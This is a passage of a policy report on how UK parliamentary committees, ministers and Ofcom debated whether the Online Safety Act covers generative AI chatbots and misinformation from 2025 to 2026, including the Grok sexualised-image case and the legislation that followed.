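In written evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 11 April 2025, Ofcom (2025) repeated that platforms must treat AI-generated content like any other content. It added that the Act "can also apply directly to GenAI tools", depending on what they do, and referred MPs to the open letter. Ofcom also explained that little of the law applies to false information. Senders commit the new false communications offence only if they know the message is untrue, so it does not cover people who share a fake in good faith. As an example of misleading content made without AI, Ofcom cited a video of Rishi Sunak cut to suggest he did not know how to use a hammer.

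Bunting appeared before the committee eighteen days later. When Dr Allison Gardner asked about generative AI, he said the Act probably covered chatbots and character services in some circumstances but not all. Just chatting with one was "probably not a form of interaction captured by the Act", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). This was a retreat from Dawes's answer about BBC News.

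Chi Onwurah, by then the committee's chair, asked Bunting to confirm that large language models, "ChatGPT, and so forth", were not in any category that Ofcom regulated. He confirmed this, but said the Act would cover their output if people shared it. Onwurah said this seemed to be a large gap, and he agreed. Bunting was right about the models themselves, but he overstated the gap, which Dawes had earlier understated. ChatGPT is also a product that people use, and Ofcom had already written that AI products which search several websites are search services. Bunting did not mention this, or the age checks for tools that can make pornography.

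Onwurah was just as concerned about false information that people spread without AI. After the murders in Southport in 2024, a false claim that the attacker was a Muslim immigrant had helped to drive riots. Bunting accepted that the Act did not deal with such claims, except where a company had grounds to infer that the sender intended harm. Onwurah pointed out that a court had already acquitted someone charged with the false communications offence, because intent is so hard to prove. When asked whether he wanted the law to be clearer, Bunting said this was a matter for government and Parliament, and he gave Onwurah's colleague Adam Thompson the same reply a few minutes later.

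The next day Andy Burrows, of the Molly Rose Foundation, called Ofcom's response to chatbots "muddled and confused" in The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025). He said Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the Act's illegal content duties. This was partly unfair, since Ofcom had said in the open letter that some could. But the best answer MPs had received about a company's own chatbot talking to one person was "probably not". Ofcom did not give a definite no until its explainer that December.

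Breeze gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026, while Ofcom was investigating X over its chatbot, Grok. According to the uncorrected transcript, Lord Alton of Liverpool, the chair, asked whether there were any harms from AI that none of the regulators covered. Breeze said he could not immediately think of any, but that fast-moving technology produced "edge cases". He said some chatbots and image generators did "not fall squarely within" Ofcom's online safety remit.

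Peter Swallow then asked about misleading AI content that had caused real harm without provable intent. Breeze said Ofcom had no power over legal disinformation unless it came within the Act's definition of content harmful to children. He knew of no UK organisation that regulated it, which made it the kind of gap Lord Alton had asked about. Even the foreign interference offence was difficult to use, because someone had to trace the material to a foreign actor, or at least have reasonable grounds to suspect one. Breeze said the EU's Digital Services Act addressed disinformation, and that some international companies were taking action because of it.

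Baroness Chakrabarti asked whether AI needed its own regulator, as medicines do. Breeze said it depended on whether AI was more like electricity, which governments mostly regulate through its uses, or more like a medicine. He thought Ofcom understood AI well within its own sectors, and would want any new coordinating body to leave those sectors to Ofcom. He said Ofcom had about 60 AI and machine learning experts. In 2023, Dawes had counted 50 people in data science and machine learning.

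Breeze also said that Ofcom had no powers over the "upstream layer", where companies develop AI models, and so found its work with the government's AI Security Institute useful. Dawes had told Dawn Butler in 2023 that Ofcom could trace a harm back through an algorithm to the data behind it. Both statements can be true, because a social network must answer Ofcom's questions about its own algorithms, while a company that only develops models does not run a service under the Act. But a network that has built its chatbot on another company's model may not know what data went into that model.

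## How MPs and peers responded to the gaps on generative AI

Most of the committees that examined the subject concluded that the law left too much generative AI unregulated, and ministers usually replied that existing law covered enough. The two sides were often discussing different gaps. Some AI services, such as a company's own chatbot, could fall outside the Online Safety Act altogether. Platforms also had few duties over material that was false but lawful, whether a person or AI had made it. By mid-2026 ministers had changed their position considerably on chatbots but much less on lawful falsehoods.

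### The reports of 2024

The Communications and Digital Committee published its report on large language models on 2 February 2024, and the government replied on 2 May. The peers thought existing regulators such as Ofcom could oversee AI, but only with enough money and authority. They wanted the main regulators to have a standard set of powers to demand information about AI systems and test them, backed by serious penalties. The government kept to its plan of setting principles and letting each regulator apply them with its existing powers. In the Lords debate that November, recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), Baroness Stowell said the committee's overall assessment still looked sound.

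The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, then chaired by Greg Clark, reported on the governance of AI at the end of May 2024, days before Parliament dissolved for the general election. The MPs thought the £10 million that ministers had offered Ofcom and other regulators was far too little compared with the resources of AI companies. They also wanted regulators to punish platforms that were slow to remove deepfakes meant to sway the vote, if necessary by holding senior managers personally liable. Ofcom could not have done this in time, as Dawes had told the committee seven months earlier. The committee published the new government's reply, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), in January 2025, six months after the election.

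Dame Margaret Beckett, who chaired the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, went further in a letter that May, proposing to make political deepfakes illegal. This would have addressed a weakness in the law, since such deepfakes are often lawful. But satirists also make them, and a ban that exempted satire would have required platforms to guess the maker's intent, which is already the difficulty with the false communications offence.

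### The July 2025 report

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, chaired by Onwurah, returned to the subject after the Southport murders and the riots that followed. It held four evidence sessions, received more than 80 written submissions and published *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* on 11 July 2025. The MPs concluded that even a fully enforced Act would have done little about the posts that contributed to the violence, because Parliament had designed it to deal with illegal content and harm to children.

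AI had played only a modest part in the riots. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, had overruled Meta's decision to leave up two hateful pictures of Muslims that were probably AI-generated. One analyst suspected that Channel3Now, a website that spread a false name for the attacker, was using AI to gather material from other media. The committee was more worried about the next crisis. Witnesses told it that someone could build a system for tailoring propaganda for as little as $400, and that a simple script could generate 1,000 versions of a false message and learn from the ones that attracted attention. These claims were about what was possible, and some came from organisations that campaign against disinformation or sell tools to detect it. The committee's figures on AI errors are even less useful, because the estimates it cited of how often models invent information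 range from 0.7% to 79% of answers, depending on the model and the task.

The committee's case on the law was stronger. Ofcom had told the MPs that the law was "not entirely clear" in some areas, including chatbots, but Baroness Jones, the technology minister, had told them that "the Online Safety Act does cover generative AI". The committee saw "contradiction and confusion" between the regulator and the government, and expected senior officials and ministers to agree on what the Act did. It also said Ofcom had at times seemed complacent, "slipping into the role of mediator between the industry and the consumer".

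The MPs had reason to be annoyed, but they were themselves confused about the Act's numbered categories, which only decide which services have extra duties. They complained that AI platforms did not appear in the categories, and they treated any AI service where users share content as Category 1, which is for the largest user-to-user services. A small site where people share AI images has the basic safety duties without being in any category.

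Extending the Act to more generative AI services would not have been enough, as one of the committee's examples shows. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, had given inaccurate IQ figures for different nationalities and ethnicities, reflecting racist ideas. The Act already treats a summary that draws on several websites as part of a search service, but it did little about those figures because publishing a false statistic to adults is generally lawful.

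The committee therefore asked for new duties as well as wider coverage. It wanted a law requiring generative AI platforms to:

- assess the risks of different prompts and outputs, including misleading ones, and send the assessments to Ofcom
- explain to Ofcom how their models handle sensitive topics and what stops them producing illegal material or material harmful to children
- give users ways to complain and to flag outputs
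- keep inappropriate or harmful outputs away from children

AI companies would also have to give independent researchers information about their training data, safety mechanisms and internal decisions. Another recommendation was to automatically label all AI-generated media, including with visible watermarks "that cannot be removed". Such watermarks are probably unachievable, because people can crop them out of an image, and anyone running a freely available model on their own computer can leave them out.

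The MPs wanted minimum standards for how social networks handle misleading content, including demoting claims that fact-checkers had found false. Platforms would have to assess the risks of legal but harmful content, focusing on their recommendation algorithms. The committee also asked Ofcom and the government to confirm that a service must act on every risk it identifies, even if Ofcom's codes contain no measure for it. That would have dealt with much of the "safe harbour" problem Lord Knight raised with Dawes three months later.

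Parliament had amended the Bill so that a service's level of risk could put it in a higher category, but ministers later set the thresholds by size, on Ofcom's advice. The MPs on the committee objected and wanted Ofcom to create a category for "small but risky" services. Ofcom already had a taskforce for such services, which had contacted more than 25 of them, including the suicide forum that Clifton-Brown had raised in 2023.

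### The government's answer

The government and Ofcom replied to the committee on 17 October 2025. Both argued that existing powers were enough, according to MLex's *UK government, online regulator reject call for tougher rules for algorithms* (2025). The law firms Lewis Silkin and Wiggin set out the reasons given on AI and advertising in *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) and *Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms*, respectively. Onwurah later wrote that ministers had accepted almost all of the committee's conclusions but almost none of its recommendations.

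| Recommendation | Government's answer |
|---|---|
| A law covering generative AI platforms | Rejected. The Act already regulated AI-generated content and services, and Ofcom and the AI Security Institute were working on the risks |
| New duties on misinformation and the algorithms that spread it | Rejected. Existing powers and frameworks were enough |
| New obligations for small but risky platforms | Rejected on the same grounds, with Ofcom's support |
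| A new body to oversee digital advertising | Not accepted. Ministers would keep the issue "under review" and did not want to undermine advertising's value to the creative industries |

The answer on AI was only partly right, because the Act covered AI-generated content that people posted on social networks but not every chatbot, as Ofcom explained that December. The AI Security Institute was not much of a substitute, since it studies the risks of advanced models and has no power to order a company to change one. Onwurah said the committee "is not convinced by this argument", according to PoliticsHome's *There'll Be More Southport-Style Riots If Government Doesn't Tackle Misinformation, Committee Warns*.

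The committee argued that false content spreads partly because it earns advertising money, so rules on AI would not remove the incentive. Ministers pointed to existing bodies, including a working group of the Online Advertising Taskforce. According to Beyond The Vote (2026), the committee noted in July 2026 that the taskforce was supposed to meet quarterly but had last met in November 2025, and had taken no visible action since then on the funding of lawful but harmful content.

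The best argument against the committee's wider plan is that it could restrict free expression. *Science Innovation and Tech Committee submission on algorithms and misinformation* (2025), by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, urged the government to focus on upholding the law online while protecting free speech and privacy. The group also told MPs, as others did, that the false communications offence was too vague. The committee tried to address such concerns by saying that neither governments nor companies should be "arbiters of truth". But a law requiring platforms to demote whatever fact-checkers rejected would come close to giving fact-checkers that role.

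The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation supported the committee. It had told the inquiry that AI tools were widely available and could be used to produce harmful content with little effort or money. That supports regulating the companies that make the tools, since a regulator that waits for each image to reach a social network will always be behind. The free speech objection is also much weaker here, because a duty to stop a chatbot producing child abuse images does not require anyone to decide which political claims are true. The duty may still affect privacy if companies meet it by monitoring conversations.

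### Grok

Onwurah kept pressing ministers on chatbots. According to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025), she asked on 12 November 2025 when the Act covered a chatbot's advice. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, replied that it covered chatbots with live search and user-to-user features, and that the government was still reviewing the Act's scope. As Narayan recalled in UK Parliament's *Internet* (2026), Liz Kendall, the Secretary of State, confirmed on 3 December that the government was exploring whether chatbots needed further measures. The government had told the committee less than seven weeks before Kendall's statement that no new law was necessary.

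Then X, the social network owned by Elon Musk, added an image-editing feature to its AI tool, Grok. People used it to make sexual images of women and children without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images. *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (TheyWorkForYou, 2026), a letter to Kendall with 48 signatures, cited this estimate and said thousands of the images appeared to show children.

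On 12 January, Kendall told MPs that the content on X was "not just an affront to decent society, it is illegal" (*Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, 2026). The Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and reports child abuse images online, had described "criminal imagery" of girls as young as 11. Hansard's *Social Media* (2026) records the exchange that followed. Kendall treated the Act as a law that Ofcom could use against X. Onwurah and Emily Darlington, who sit on the same committee, and Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, doubted that it went far enough on AI.

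Kendall's account was right for images shared on X, which has the same duties over illegal content as any other social network, but the critics were right about AI tools more generally. If someone makes the same picture with a chatbot whose output other users cannot see, the Act may require only an age check.

The criminal law also had a gap that Parliament had already voted to close. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, but ministers had not yet brought the offence into force. They now promised to do so within the week. According to UK Parliament, Baroness Keeley welcomed this at a Lords committee session soon afterwards and said the committee's members were "appalled" by the reports about Grok. The offence lets the police pursue people who make or request these images, but does not by itself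 require AI companies to build safer tools.

In January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its duties under the Act. It was still investigating on 4 February, when it wrote to Onwurah's committee about the Grok deepfakes. It is not clear whether the investigation has ended.

The case changed the government's position more visibly than the committee's report had. DW reported that Keir Starmer, as prime minister, conceded that technology moved so fast that "the legislation struggles to keep up", and set out a plan to bring all chatbots under the Act. The committee had made much the same point in July 2025, but ministers had rejected its remedy.

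### What had changed by the end of 2026

The MPs did not treat the plan as a solution. On 24 March they questioned X, TikTok, Meta and Google again for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026). In a letter to Kendall and Narayan on 29 April, *Consultation on "Growing up in the online world"* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), Onwurah urged them to reconsider the recommendations they had rejected. She said the Act still did not cover chatbots "using closed databases", which do not search the web, and would have to be amended to close the gap.

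Her letter also offered a better definition than the 2025 report had. She wrote that any new rules should apply to services according to what they do, and should include any service where users can post comments or "directly interact with a person or an AI". Under that test, it would no longer matter whether a chatbot searched one website or several, or whether another user could see the conversation. But the definition would cover a shop's customer service bot as well as an AI companion, so Ofcom would need to keep the duties light where the risk was low.

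Kendall told MPs on 20 May that much of this was already done. She said she had made it "a requirement in law that chatbots must protect users from illegal content" and had created a new criminal offence to ban nudification apps, which make people in photographs appear naked. Platforms would also have to remove intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours, according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). The ban on nudification apps goes further than the 2025 offence because it targets the tools as well as their users.

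Her department was more cautious about chatbots. In a written answer on 5 June, it said the Act required "some AI chatbots" to protect their users from illegal content (UK Parliament, 2026). Both statements could be true if Parliament had approved a wider duty that was not yet in force. But the written answer was probably the better guide for someone using a chatbot that June, because ministers had yet to show that every chatbot was covered.

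More measures were on the way. According to Hansard, a minister told MPs that summer that the government had also banned sexualised companion chatbots and similar features in general chatbots. By then, the researcher-backed case for wider rules had become part of a larger argument about childhood. Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Secretary of State* (2026) records that Kendall wrote to Onwurah's committee on 29 June about regulating chatbots alongside a social media ban for under-16s.

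Kendall had said in May that she intended to pass any required legislation by the end of the year, according to Hansard. It is not clear that all of it was in force by December 2026. Even a duty covering every chatbot would not address much of the committee's 2025 report if it applied only to illegal content, because a chatbot could still give an adult a false account of a riot or an election without breaking the law.
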